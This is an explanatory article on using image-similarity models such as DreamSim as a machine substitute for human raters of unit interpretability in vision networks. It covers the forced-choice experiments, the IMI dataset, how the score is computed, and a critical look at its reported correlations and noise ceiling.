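# Image-similarity models as stand-ins for human raters of unit interpretability

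## What do human raters do in a unit interpretability experiment?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network works by studying its internal parts. In networks that process images, researchers often study one small part at a time, called a unit, and look for the visual pattern that activates it. Some units are easy to interpret because the photographs that activate them most strongly all show dogs, for example, while others respond to photographs with nothing obvious in common. To measure how interpretable a unit is, researchers show people pictures that activate it and ask them to predict its response to new ones. Because these experiments are slow and expensive, some researchers have since 2024 given the raters' task to image-similarity models, which are networks that score how similar two pictures look to people.

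### Units

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low where it doesn't. When the unit is a channel, its activation for an image is the average of this grid over all image positions. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), which introduced the main machine substitute for raters, also uses "unit" for single neurons and for arbitrary weighted combinations of units, which amount to directions in the network's activations.

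Interpretability researchers study units one at a time, as neuroscientists do with cells. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, for example, sorted individual cells of the cat's visual cortex into types in 1962. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) draw this parallel in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They explain that researchers hope to learn the features that units respond to and then trace how the network combines them into circuits. This assumes that each channel's activation signals the presence of some feature in the image. A network might instead spread each feature over many units, and one unit might respond to several unrelated concepts (researchers call such a unit polysemantic). Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel argue that the approach can't be entirely misguided, because people predict the behavior of single units better than chance, but they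 accept that other ways of encoding features remain possible.

Researchers use two kinds of pictures to show what a unit responds to. They can search a large collection for the photographs that activate the unit most, or they can make a synthetic image, called a feature visualization, by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step until the activation is very high. Features seldom occur alone in photographs. If a unit responds to feathers, nearly all its top photographs will contain birds, and a viewer can't easily tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. Researchers hoped feature visualizations would isolate the feature, and for some years they relied on them without measuring how much they helped people.

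### One trial

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran such an experiment in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, and later work has kept their design. A rater sees twenty photographs on a screen. On one side are nine positive explanation images, which activate a certain unit very strongly. On the other are nine negative explanation images, which push the unit's activation about as low as any photograph does; activations here can fall below zero. In the middle are two query images, one from each extreme. The rater chooses the one they think activates the unit more strongly by clicking a number from 1 to 3 next to it, according to their confidence. The screen then shows the right answer, and the next trial concerns a different unit. Psychologists call this a forced-choice task because the rater has two options and cannot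 abstain, so blind guessing gets 50% right.

The rater needs no knowledge of neural networks. Borowski and colleagues told their lay participants that the positive images were the "favorite images" of a "computer program". In a larger 2023 experiment, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel left out this explanation so that people could answer without knowing what the images represented. They asked, "Which image at the center matches the Right References better?" Raters therefore judge how similar images are, which is also what an image-similarity model estimates.

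A rater can get a trial right in two ways. Some of the units that Borowski and colleagues found easiest had a plain contrast between positive and negative images, such as food against cats. If the positive images show food and the negative ones show cats, a rater may recognize food in one query and choose it. Or she may see a cat in the other query, rule it out, and choose the remaining one without working out what the positive images share. Both answers count equally as correct. In interviews after the experiment, a few participants described using the second method and called the comparison with the negative images a crucial clue.

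Those remarks prompted a second experiment, in which Borowski and colleagues varied how many explanation images people saw. Showing more examples and adding negative ones both improved accuracy. Participants were right 73% of the time with one positive photograph and no negative one, and 91% of the time with nine of each.

The first experiment best shows how much the explanation images help people. Ten participants who knew convolutional networks worked through 45 units of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier also known as Inception V1. They answered correctly in 92% of trials when the explanation images were photographs and in 82% when they were feature visualizations. Without explanation images they were close to chance, so people can't work out the answer from the queries alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, still defines the usefulness of an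 explanation as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. By that definition, the photographs added roughly 40 percentage points.

The second experiment had 13 lay participants and 10 experts, and their accuracy did not differ significantly, which made it reasonable to move the task to crowd workers. Easy units had clear object parts or shapes. Units were hard when the explanation images were diverse, the decisive detail was tiny (an animal's eyes, for instance), or a query resembled both sets. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and they don't know how the participants did it.

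### From answers to a score

The Human Interpretability Score (HIS) of a unit is the share of its forced-choice trials that people answer correctly. If 24 of 30 answers are right, the HIS is 0.80. A unit scores 1 if every answer is right, and should score near 0.5 if people can only guess. Raters' confidence does not affect the score.

A single pair of queries could be unusually easy or hard, so Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel built many trials for each unit. They ranked the training photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million labelled pictures, by how strongly each activates the unit. For a set of twenty trials, the top 180 photographs were candidates for positive explanation images and the next 20 were positive queries. They divided the 180 into nine bands by activation and drew one photograph from each band for each trial, so that no trial had much stronger explanations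 than another. They did the same at the bottom of the ranking. They used ten of the twenty trials and collected three answers to each, for a total of thirty answers per unit. All the pictures in these trials come from the 200 most and the 200 least activating photographs, about 0.02% of the collection at either end, so how the unit behaves on the photographs in between does not affect its HIS.

A score based on thirty answers also varies a good deal by chance. The standard error of a share *p* from *n* independent answers is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is 0.07 for *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 30. Another thirty raters could easily put the same unit at 0.73 or 0.87. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose thirty because they were willing to accept a standard deviation of up to 0.1, and more answers per unit would have meant fewer units for the same money.

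A unit's score also depends on which explanation images participants see. For one unit in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, four of ten participants chose correctly when they saw photographs, and nine of ten when they saw feature visualizations.

### The IMI dataset

Nearly everything that researchers know about the match between human and machine scores goes back to one body of answers, the ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI) dataset. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to find out whether larger models or larger training sets make units easier to interpret. (They found no such effect. With photographs as explanations, raters scored around 80% on every model.) The dataset covers 767 units from nine image models:

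- GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, which are convolutional networks of different depth and width;
- Robust ResNet-50, the same design with training against adversarial images, that is, images with small changes meant to fool a classifier;
- Clip ResNet-50 and Clip ViT-B, which learned from 400 million images and their captions;
- ViT-B, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network and the largest of the nine.

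For each model, the team drew 84 units at random, picking a layer first and then a unit within it, because later layers have more units and would otherwise have dominated the sample. Each rater did at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials with five catch trials scattered among them that had fairly obvious answers. Sixty-three raters with 40 real trials each give 2,520 answers, or 30 per unit.

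More than 1,900 workers took part, all with at least 2,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of 99%. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then discarded the answers of anyone who missed more than one catch trial, spent under 15 seconds on the instructions, took less than 135 or more than 2,500 seconds to finish, or chose the same screen position in over 90% of trials. They kept 76,000 of 133,310 answers. Of the 57,310 they rejected, 10,570 were excluded only because the worker had taken part before. The public dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), includes the rejected answers in a separate file and stores a confidence rating and a reaction time with every choice. Its first version was slightly smaller, with over 120,000 answers.

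In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), the workshop version of their paper, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel count fourteen experimental conditions in IMI, because Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had earlier tested two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50, in several settings. For these two models, they repeated the experiment with less extreme queries, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and kept the explanation images the same. Accuracy already fell sharply at the 99th percentile. Trials with feature visualizations can't be among the fourteen conditions, since seven models had those.

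The fourteen conditions are most likely the nine models in the easy setting plus five harder runs on two of them. Three harder levels on two models would make six runs, for a total of fifteen, and the footnote that gives the count doesn't itemize it, so it's unclear which run is missing. Either way, the comparison covers nine models rather than fourteen, because five of the points are repeats of two models on harder versions of the task.

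### Why people are the bottleneck

The raters earned about 15 US dollars an hour, or 2.79 dollars a session, and the team paid for rejected sessions too. The experiment cost around 12,000 dollars, including platform fees, and produced scores for 767 units. GoogLeNet, a small network by present standards, has roughly seven thousand units, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that rating all of them would take more than 200,000 answers and 25,000 dollars.

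Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later scored more than 70 million units in 835 models by machine. They estimate that doing the same with people would cost over a billion dollars. Dividing $12,000 by 767 units gives about $16 a unit, which produces that figure when multiplied by 70 million. That rate is too high for a like-for-like comparison, because the $12,000 also paid for the trials with feature visualizations and for the harder runs. At the rate of the GoogLeNet estimate, under $4 a unit, the total would be closer to $250 million. The work would still take about ten million hours, even if everyone passed the attention checks. Nobody is going to run that experiment, or could repeat even a small part of it after each round of training to see whether a network was becoming easier to interpret.

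Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released IMI to help others find a cheap way to predict the HIS. The usual test of such a predictor is its correlation with the human scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it depends only on how similarly the two sets order the units.

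Two measures computed only from a unit's activations, local contrast and sparseness, did not predict the human interpretability scores. Local contrast measures how concentrated a unit's activation is in one spot of the image. High local contrast might make a unit easier to interpret, because a person could see what caused the activation. Across the convolutional models, however, the Spearman correlation between local contrast and the human scores lay between −0.24 and 0.14. Sparseness was tested because a unit that seldom activates might respond to something specific and recognizable. Neither measure accounts for what the explanation images look like, which is all a rater has to go on.

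## How does an image-similarity model take the rater's place?

The two failed predictors, local contrast and sparseness, were natural ones to try because they take almost no extra computation once a network has processed some images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel computed both on ImageNet's validation photographs, a smaller set that the networks don't train on. They measured sparseness both as the share of grid positions where a channel's activation is zero or negative and as the share of photographs where this holds at every position. Knowing a unit's layer didn't help much either. In most of the nine models, a layer's average human score didn't correlate substantially with its depth. The exceptions were the two CLIP models, whose later layers were easier to interpret.

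Sparseness fails as a measure of interpretability because it doesn't depend on what the activating images have in common. A unit that activates on one photograph in a thousand is equally sparse whether those photographs all show a dog's ear or share nothing that a person could name.

Human raters look at the photographs and judge how similar they are. David Klindt proposed giving this task to an image-similarity model, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed his proposal into the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS).

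### Image-similarity models

Image-similarity models compare two images by their features, the activations of a network already trained to process images. Comparing pixels is a poor guide to how alike two photographs look, since moving a dog a short way across the frame changes thousands of pixels. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel tried three of these models, including LPIPS, which takes its features from AlexNet, and DISTS, which takes them from VGG16. Both networks are early classifiers trained on ImageNet. DISTS compares texture as well as structure.

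DreamSim, the newest of the three and the one in the standard MIS, combines the features of three larger networks. CLIP and OpenCLIP learned from images with captions, and DINO learned from images alone. Its developers then adjusted the combined features to human judgments. They used diffusion models to generate about 20,000 triplets, each consisting of a reference image and two variants of it, and asked people which variant looked more like the reference. The full model matches people's choices on this dataset 96.2% of the time. Versions with a single network run about three times faster and reach 94 to 95.5%.

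The human judgments used to train DreamSim also come from a forced-choice task, but a much simpler one than the unit experiment. People compared two images with a single reference instead of eighteen explanation images, and they didn't have to find what a group of images had in common. DreamSim was trained only on synthetic images, but it works well on real photographs. It responds mostly to foreground objects and to what an image depicts, and less to color and layout.

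DreamSim compares two images by turning each into a long list of numbers, which you can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### From similarities to a score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel write *f* for the similarity of two images, *q*⁺ for the strongly activating query, *q*⁻ for the weakly activating query, and *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ for the positive and negative explanation images. They score a unit in five steps.

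1. Rank the training photographs of ImageNet by how strongly they activate the unit, and take the *N*(*K* + 1) most and least activating ones. *K* is the number of explanation images of each kind in a task, and *N* is the number of tasks. With *K* = 9 and *N* = 20, this makes 200 photographs from each end. Sort them into explanation images and queries for the twenty tasks as in the human experiment.
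2. For each query in a task, average its similarity to the nine images of each set. The result is *s*(*q*, *E*), the mean of *f*(*q*, *e*) over all images *e* in *E*.
3. Work out how much closer each query is to the positive set than to the negative set: Δ⁺ = *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻) for the positive query, and Δ⁻ = *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻) for the negative one.
4. Turn the difference into a probability of answering correctly, *p* = σ(α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)). Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. The constant α sets how quickly it gets there.
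5. Average *p* over the twenty tasks. The average is the unit's MIS.

The project page calls the fourth step a "simple (hard-coded) binary classifier", which means nobody trained it. The twenty tasks use each of the 400 photographs once and need 720 comparisons, 36 per task.

The formula becomes easier to read if one writes out both differences and regroups the terms:

Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = [*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) + *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)] − [*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻) + *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺)]

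The first bracket is the total similarity when each query is paired with its own set, and the second is the total when the queries are swapped. The answer is correct if the first total is higher. An image that resembles nearly everything, such as a cluttered street scene, doesn't bias the result. If the positive query were 0.1 more similar to every explanation image, both totals would rise by 0.1 and the difference would stay the same.

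The formula also allows for the process of elimination that some human participants described. Suppose the positive query has a similarity of 0.30 to the positive images and 0.35 to the negative images, while the negative query has a similarity of 0.20 to the positive images and 0.50 to the negative images. The right pairing totals 0.80 and the wrong one 0.55, so the model answers correctly, although the positive query alone would have led to the wrong answer.

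Because the similarities are cosines, the calculation has a simple geometric meaning. Scale every image's arrow to length 1 and call it *u*. The similarity of two images is then the dot product of their arrows, and a query's mean similarity to nine images equals its dot product with *m*(*E*), the average of the nine arrows. The whole difference shrinks to one product:

Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = (*u*(*q*⁺) − *u*(*q*⁻)) · (*m*(*E*⁺) − *m*(*E*⁻))

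The score is positive when the step from the negative to the positive query points in roughly the same direction as the step from the average negative explanation image to the average positive one. So the nine images of a set affect the score only through their average. If three positive images show cars and six show cats, a query showing a car might have a similarity of 0.6 to each car image and 0.15 to each cat image. The mean is only 0.30, though a person might notice the three cars immediately. Taking the highest of the nine similarities would give 0.6. The definition leaves open how to combine the nine numbers, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel chose the mean.

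### One task in numbers

Suppose that a unit responds to dogs and that DreamSim gives these mean similarities for one of its tasks:

| | Nine positive explanation images | Nine negative explanation images |
|---|---|---|
| Positive query | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Negative query | 0.28 | 0.40 |

The positive query is 0.30 closer to the positive set, so Δ⁺ = 0.30. The negative query is 0.12 closer to the negative set, so Δ⁻ = −0.12. The difference is Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = 0.30 − (−0.12) = 0.42, and both queries support the right answer.

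Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel give α as 0.16. Their formula multiplies 0.42 by 0.16 to get 0.067. The sigmoid of 0.067 is 0.52, which is barely better than guessing on a task that looks easy.

No unit could score higher than 0.65, whatever images were chosen. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ each lie between −2 and 2, and their difference can't exceed 4. Four times 0.16 is 0.64, and the sigmoid of 0.64 is 0.65. Yet in the published results, the average over all units of a model is between about 0.80 and 0.91, and the highest-scoring units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 average 0.99. Even the 42 lowest-scoring units picked from GoogLeNet average 0.63, close to the maximum.

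The published scores make sense if one divides by 0.16 instead. The difference of 0.42 then becomes 2.6, and the probability is 0.93. The table below gives the difference Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ a task would need to reach several probabilities under each reading.

| Probability of a correct answer | Difference needed if α multiplies | Difference needed if α divides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 8.7 | 0.22 |
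| 0.90 | 13.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 28.7 | 0.74 |

Every value in the middle column except the first is impossible, and a difference of 2.5 would require strongly negative similarities. The values in the right-hand column are about what one would expect from photographs that look more or less alike.

The printed formula appears with the same value of α in the February 2024 preprint, the workshop version and the final paper, so it isn't a slip in one version. Most likely, 0.16 is a temperature, a number that divides the input of a sigmoid, and the formula mistakenly multiplies by it. Similarities on a larger scale, such as percentages, would also allow scores above the limit of 0.65, but the final paper describes DreamSim's similarity as a plain cosine. The case for division rests on this arithmetic alone, so anyone recomputing the scores should check the original code first.

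Whether α multiplies or divides the difference in similarity can change which units rank higher, as well as their scores. For example, two units can have the same average difference of 0.3 over twenty tasks, one with 0.3 in every task and the other with 0.7 in ten tasks and −0.1 in the other ten. If α multiplies, the inputs are so small that the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, and both units score 0.51. If α divides, the first unit scores 0.87 and the second 0.67, because the second unit's ten easy tasks are already close to the maximum of 1 and can't make up for the ten with negative differences. A person who always chose the more similar query would also do better on the first unit, with twenty right answers instead of ten.

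### Probabilities and counted answers

The Human Interpretability Score (HIS) counts correct answers, while the MIS averages the probabilities of a correct answer. A task with a probability of 0.55 contributes 0.55 to the average, though a rater who followed the similarities exactly would get it right every time. Counting the formula's answers as right or wrong would give this task the same score as one with a probability of 0.99.

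Averaging imitates a group of raters better because people disagree when two queries are almost equally similar to the explanation images, and some choose the wrong one. If *p* were exactly the share of people who answer each task correctly, its average over tasks would be the HIS expected from a large number of raters. But Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel chose α only so that the machine scores covered approximately the same range as the human scores on a random 5% of the units in the IMI dataset, or about 38 units. An MIS of 0.8 is therefore meant to be comparable with an HIS of 0.8, but a *p* of 0.93 for a particular task does not guarantee that people get it right 93% of the time.

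Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel advised anyone training a predictor on IMI to choose the held-out test units according to the predictor's purpose, because a predictor meant for unfamiliar models needs a different test from one meant for a single model. The MIS hardly uses IMI for training. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel point out that α is its only free parameter, so there is little risk of overfitting to the IMI units. That is true of fitted parameters, but the similarity model and the use of the mean are also choices, and other choices would give different scores. LPIPS and DISTS, for example, rank whole models about as well as DreamSim but are less accurate for single units.

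They took the number of tasks from the earlier human experiments, which used up to twenty per unit. To see how much this number matters, they recomputed the scores of GoogLeNet's units with 1 to 19 tasks and compared them with the scores from twenty. The gap shrank steadily as they added tasks. It had to reach zero at twenty, where both scores are the same, so the test shows how fast the score settles but not whether twenty tasks are enough. The gap closed more slowly when they rebuilt all tasks for each new number, as happens in practice. Using more tasks means taking images from further in from both ends of the ranking. A hundred tasks would use the top and bottom thousand photographs, so the explanation images and queries would be less extreme on average.

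### What a score belongs to

Like the HIS, the MIS depends on both the unit and the method used to explain it. The same unit can score differently with photographs than with synthetic explanation images, because the similarities in the second step change. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel use photographs for their main results, since these had helped people most. They also compute scores for feature visualizations with α unchanged, but warn that other kinds of explanation may need other settings. If a method produces different explanation images on each run, they recommend averaging over several runs.

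One could combine a unit's scores for several methods into a general score. In the preprint and the workshop version, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggested taking the highest score, so a unit would count as interpretable if at least one method made it so. The final paper mentions combining the scores but doesn't specify how.

Some units get no score. If a unit's highest and lowest activations over the whole ImageNet training set differ by less than 10⁻⁸, it responds to every photograph in the same way, and there is nothing to explain. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel call such units constant and leave them out, so a model's average MIS describes only the units whose responses vary. Of the 835 models they examined, 256 had no constant units, but in 22 models more than 5% of all units were constant.

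### Why it is cheap

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel report that scoring a model's units takes less than an hour on average on a single older graphics processor (GPU), such as an RTX 2080 Ti or a V100. All their experiments together took about 1,000 GPU hours and covered more than 70 million units, or roughly twenty units per second per GPU.

The method is fast because the network under study and DreamSim each process the ImageNet training photographs only once, and the results are stored. A single pass through the network under study gives the activations of all its units. The ranking of photographs for each unit, the explanation images and the queries all follow from these activations. DreamSim's features depend only on the photograph, so the same stored features serve for every unit of every model. Comparing two images then requires only looking up their features and computing a cosine.

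With this storage, DreamSim has to process about 1.3 million photographs, the size of the training set, rather than 400 for each unit, which would be 28 billion for 70 million units. The storage is hardly worthwhile for a single unit, but when there are thousands, it means the comparison step takes almost no computation.

These savings apply to photographs. Feature visualizations have to be made separately for each unit by running the network forward and backward hundreds of times, and DreamSim then has to process the new images. For the IMI experiment, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used 25 GPUs for about twelve hours to make the visualizations for 100 units of one model, or about three GPU hours per unit. At that rate, GoogLeNet's seven thousand units would take about 21,000 GPU hours, around twenty times as many as all the experiments with the MIS combined. Their procedure was unusually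 thorough because it searched for the best settings for every unit, and a simpler one would take less computing. Even so, the machine score removes only the cost of the raters, and with feature visualizations most of the computing goes into making the explanation images.

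## How closely do machine scores match human scores?

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel tested in two ways whether the MIS agrees with human raters. First, they computed the MIS for the units in the IMI dataset, which already had human scores. Second, they used the MIS to find new units with very high or very low scores, and paid people to rate them.

### Agreement with existing human scores

On the IMI dataset, a model's average machine interpretability score (MIS) and average human interpretability score (HIS) have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 and a Spearman correlation of 0.94. For single units, both correlations are 0.80. Local contrast and sparseness match human scores much less closely than MIS does.

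If machine and human scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions with a correlation of *r*, they put two randomly chosen units in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. For *r* = 0.80 this is about 80%, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. Some of the remaining 20% are pairs that the human raters put in the wrong order by chance, since each HIS rests on only about thirty answers.

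With feature visualizations as explanation images, the average machine and human scores for each model have correlations of 0.95 (Pearson) and 0.88 (Spearman). These correlations cover at most seven models, because Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel made no visualizations for the two vision transformers. There is no published correlation for single units, so nobody knows how well the MIS predicts which units people can interpret from these visualizations.

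### Why model averages are a weak test

Even a poor similarity model can reach a correlation of 0.98, so that figure is less impressive than it looks next to 0.80. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel repeated the comparison with LPIPS and DISTS in place of DreamSim.

| Correlation with the HIS | LPIPS | DISTS | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model averages, Pearson | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Model averages, Spearman | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
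| Single units, Pearson and Spearman | 0.50–0.52 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The three similarity measures match human scores about equally well when scores are averaged by model, with DreamSim slightly behind the other two. For single units, LPIPS does much worse than the others. The formula above implies that LPIPS would put two units in the same order as the human raters about 67% of the time.

Averaging hides the difference between LPIPS and DreamSim because errors on single units largely cancel. Suppose the HIS of units has a standard deviation of 0.13. With a correlation of 0.5, LPIPS predicts a single unit's HIS with an error of about 0.11. If the errors are independent, the error in the average over 84 units is only 0.11/√84, or 0.012. DreamSim's errors would be 0.08 for a unit and 0.009 for the average. Both errors are tiny when scores are averaged over a model's units, though DreamSim is much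 better at predicting the scores of single units, which is the purpose of the MIS.

The same thing happens in a second set of plots, where Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel binned the units by MIS and averaged the HIS in each bin. They explain in the workshop version of their paper that this reduces the noise in the human scores. The correlation rises to 0.99 for DreamSim, but also to 0.95 for LPIPS. Averaging within a bin removes the raters' chance errors along with the similarity model's real mistakes, so the plots mainly show that the average HIS rises steadily with the MIS.

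The harder runs of the human experiment raise the model-level correlation further. In the easy setting, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that most differences between the nine models weren't statistically significant. People did much worse on the harder repeats of ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50, which probably make up five of the fourteen points in the comparison. Their less extreme queries should also look less like the explanation images, so almost any similarity model will give these runs lower scores. In addition, 63 of the 80 units were the same at every difficulty level, so the repeats aren't fresh samples of units.

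For example, suppose that the five harder runs score 0.15 lower than the nine easy ones on both measures, and that within each group the MIS and the HIS are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 0.02. The Pearson correlation over all fourteen points would still be 0.93.

Spearman's correlation is harder to inflate in this way. If the five harder runs took the last five places in both rankings, in the same order, and the nine models were ordered at random, the correlation would average 0.74. The actual value is 0.94. If the harder runs do fill the last five places in both rankings, the correlation among the nine models alone is at least 0.77. The MIS therefore seems to capture some of the differences between models. For example, GoogLeNet ranks above ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers on both scores.

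Nine models is a small sample, and their human ranking is uncertain. With 84 units per model and a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.15 between units, the standard error of a model's average HIS is about 0.015. Models that differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 could easily swap places in a new experiment, so a perfect match with the published ranking would be partly luck.

### Does the agreement hold within a single model?

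The correlation of 0.80 pools units from all the models, so in principle it could come from differences between models, even if machine and human scores agree little within each one. A researcher deciding which units of one network are worth studying needs to know how well the scores agree within that network, which Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel don't report.

One can estimate how much pooling could matter. When conditions account for the same share *w* of the variance in both scores, the pooled correlation is a weighted average:

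*r*(pooled) = *w* · *r*(between conditions) + (1 − *w*) · *r*(within conditions)

For the nine models in the easy setting, *w* is small. If the model averages have a standard deviation of 0.03 and individual units have one of 0.15, *w* is 0.04 and the correlation within models is 0.79, so pooling would hardly change the correlation.

Differences in average scores would matter more if the 0.80 correlation includes the harder runs, which have much lower averages. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel describe their plot as showing every unit in *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (IMI), but it's unclear whether a unit that people rated at several levels of difficulty appears more than once. With the harder runs included, *w* might be about 0.25, and the correlation within conditions would be about 0.74. That is still strong, so differences between models can't explain most of the agreement. The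 correlation for an individual model could be higher or lower than this average. Anyone with the machine scores could check, because the human answers in IMI are public.

### Units chosen before anyone rated them

The new experiment gives direct evidence on two models, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel selected the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest from all the units in each model that people had not yet rated. The highest-scoring units had an average MIS of 0.99 in both models. The lowest-scoring ones averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The team then recruited 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to do the usual forced-choice task.

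The 236 people and 168 units are consistent with the earlier design of about thirty answers per unit. In the IMI experiment, 57% of the answers remained after the attention checks. If the share was similar here, about 135 people passed, and at 40 trials each they would have given about 32 answers per unit.

In both models, as predicted, people did significantly better on the high-scoring units than on the randomly drawn units from IMI, and significantly worse on the low-scoring ones. The MIS and the HIS have a Pearson correlation of 0.85 and a Spearman correlation of 0.81 over the newly rated units.

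Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel selected units and predicted how people would do on them. They call this a causal experiment, as opposed to the correlations on IMI, but it is a test of prediction because nobody changed a unit to see whether people would find it easier. The test is still valuable because the score was complete before the human answers existed, so those answers could not have influenced its design.

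Picking extreme units raises a correlation by itself, so the correlation of 0.85 doesn't mean that the MIS did better here than on IMI. Similarly, height correlates more strongly with weight in a group of very tall and very short people than in a random group. The errors in predicting weight from height are about as large in both groups, but heights vary much more in the first.

The spread of the MIS in each sample gives an estimate of how much selection alone would raise the correlation. A correlation of 0.80 means that the MIS accounts for 64% of the variance in the human scores and leaves 36% unexplained, a ratio of 1.78. The new sample has two equal groups with average MIS values of 0.99 and about 0.61, so its standard deviation is at least 0.19. If the MIS of the IMI units has a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.15, similar to the range assumed here for the human scores, the variance in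 the new sample is 1.6 to 2.5 times as large. If the errors stay the same size, the correlation should rise to between 0.86 and 0.90. The observed 0.85 is slightly below that range, so selection alone can account for the increase.

Spearman's correlation also comes mostly from the difference between the high-scoring and low-scoring groups. It would be 0.75 if humans rated every high-scoring unit above every low-scoring one and the order within each group were random. The observed correlation is 0.81, so the order within the groups adds little. It could not be expected to add much, since units with an average MIS of 0.99 hardly differ from one another.

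The experiment shows that the MIS can find units at the two ends of a network's interpretability range. The 42 units at each end are well under 1% of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand, and the result doesn't show how well the score ranks the ordinary units in between. The 0.80 on IMI is a better guide to those, because Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel drew the units at random.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel report that the average human scores were close to the machine averages, which may be more impressive than the correlation. Among the most extreme of several thousand predictions, some will be extreme only because of error, so the true values should be closer to the middle. There was little sign of this, although the one fitted constant, α, came from about 38 ordinary units.

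### How high could the correlation be?

The noise ceiling is the highest correlation with the IMI scores that a perfect predictor could reach. For each unit, such a predictor would output the share of correct answers that an unlimited number of people would give. Its correlation with the IMI scores would still be below 1, because each score comes from thirty answers and so contains random error.

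Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate that machine scores can reach a Pearson correlation of at most 0.82 with human scores. DreamSim reaches 0.80, which they call "almost perfect". If they are right, DreamSim has almost no room to improve, and the remaining disagreement comes from the human data.

The standard way to find a ceiling starts from the fact that the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the noise. The correlation between the true and the observed scores is the ratio of their standard deviations, so

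ceiling = √(1 − noise variance / observed variance)

For thirty independent answers and a mean HIS of 0.83, the noise variance is about 0.83 × 0.17 / 30 = 0.0047. The ceiling then depends on how much the units' observed scores differ. A standard deviation of 0.12 gives an observed variance of 0.0144 and a ceiling of √(1 − 0.0047/0.0144), or 0.82. A standard deviation of 0.15 gives 0.89. (Computing the noise for each unit separately, rather than from the mean score, raises these to about 0.83 and 0.90.)

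Dividing the observed correlation of 0.80 by the ceiling estimates how well the MIS would correlate with units' true scores, meaning noise-free human scores. Squaring the result gives the share of the variance in true scores that the MIS explains. The last column of the table gives the typical distance between a unit's true score and the best straight-line prediction from its MIS.

| Standard deviation of HIS | Noise ceiling | Correlation with noise-free scores | True variance explained | Typical error |
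|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 95% | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 81% | 0.06 |

In the first case, "almost perfect" is a fair description. In the second, the MIS does not account for about a fifth of the real variation between units. A unit with a predicted score of 0.80 could easily have a true score of 0.74 or 0.86, and some units would be further off.

A pilot study weakly supports the larger spread. Before collecting IMI, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested themselves and other lab members on units of GoogLeNet and Robust ResNet-50, and found standard deviations of 0.15. The pilot had different raters and only two models, though, so IMI's spread could differ.

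Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel warn that showing an improvement over DreamSim might require more human answers, because their score is already close to the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.89, however, a better similarity model could raise the correlation by up to 0.09, and a gain that large would be visible in the existing data.

### Where does 0.82 come from?

The published description of the ceiling doesn't match its published value. In an appendix, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel say they simulated raters who answer correctly with a probability equal to the unit's HIS, correlated the simulated scores with the MIS, and repeated this 1,000 times.

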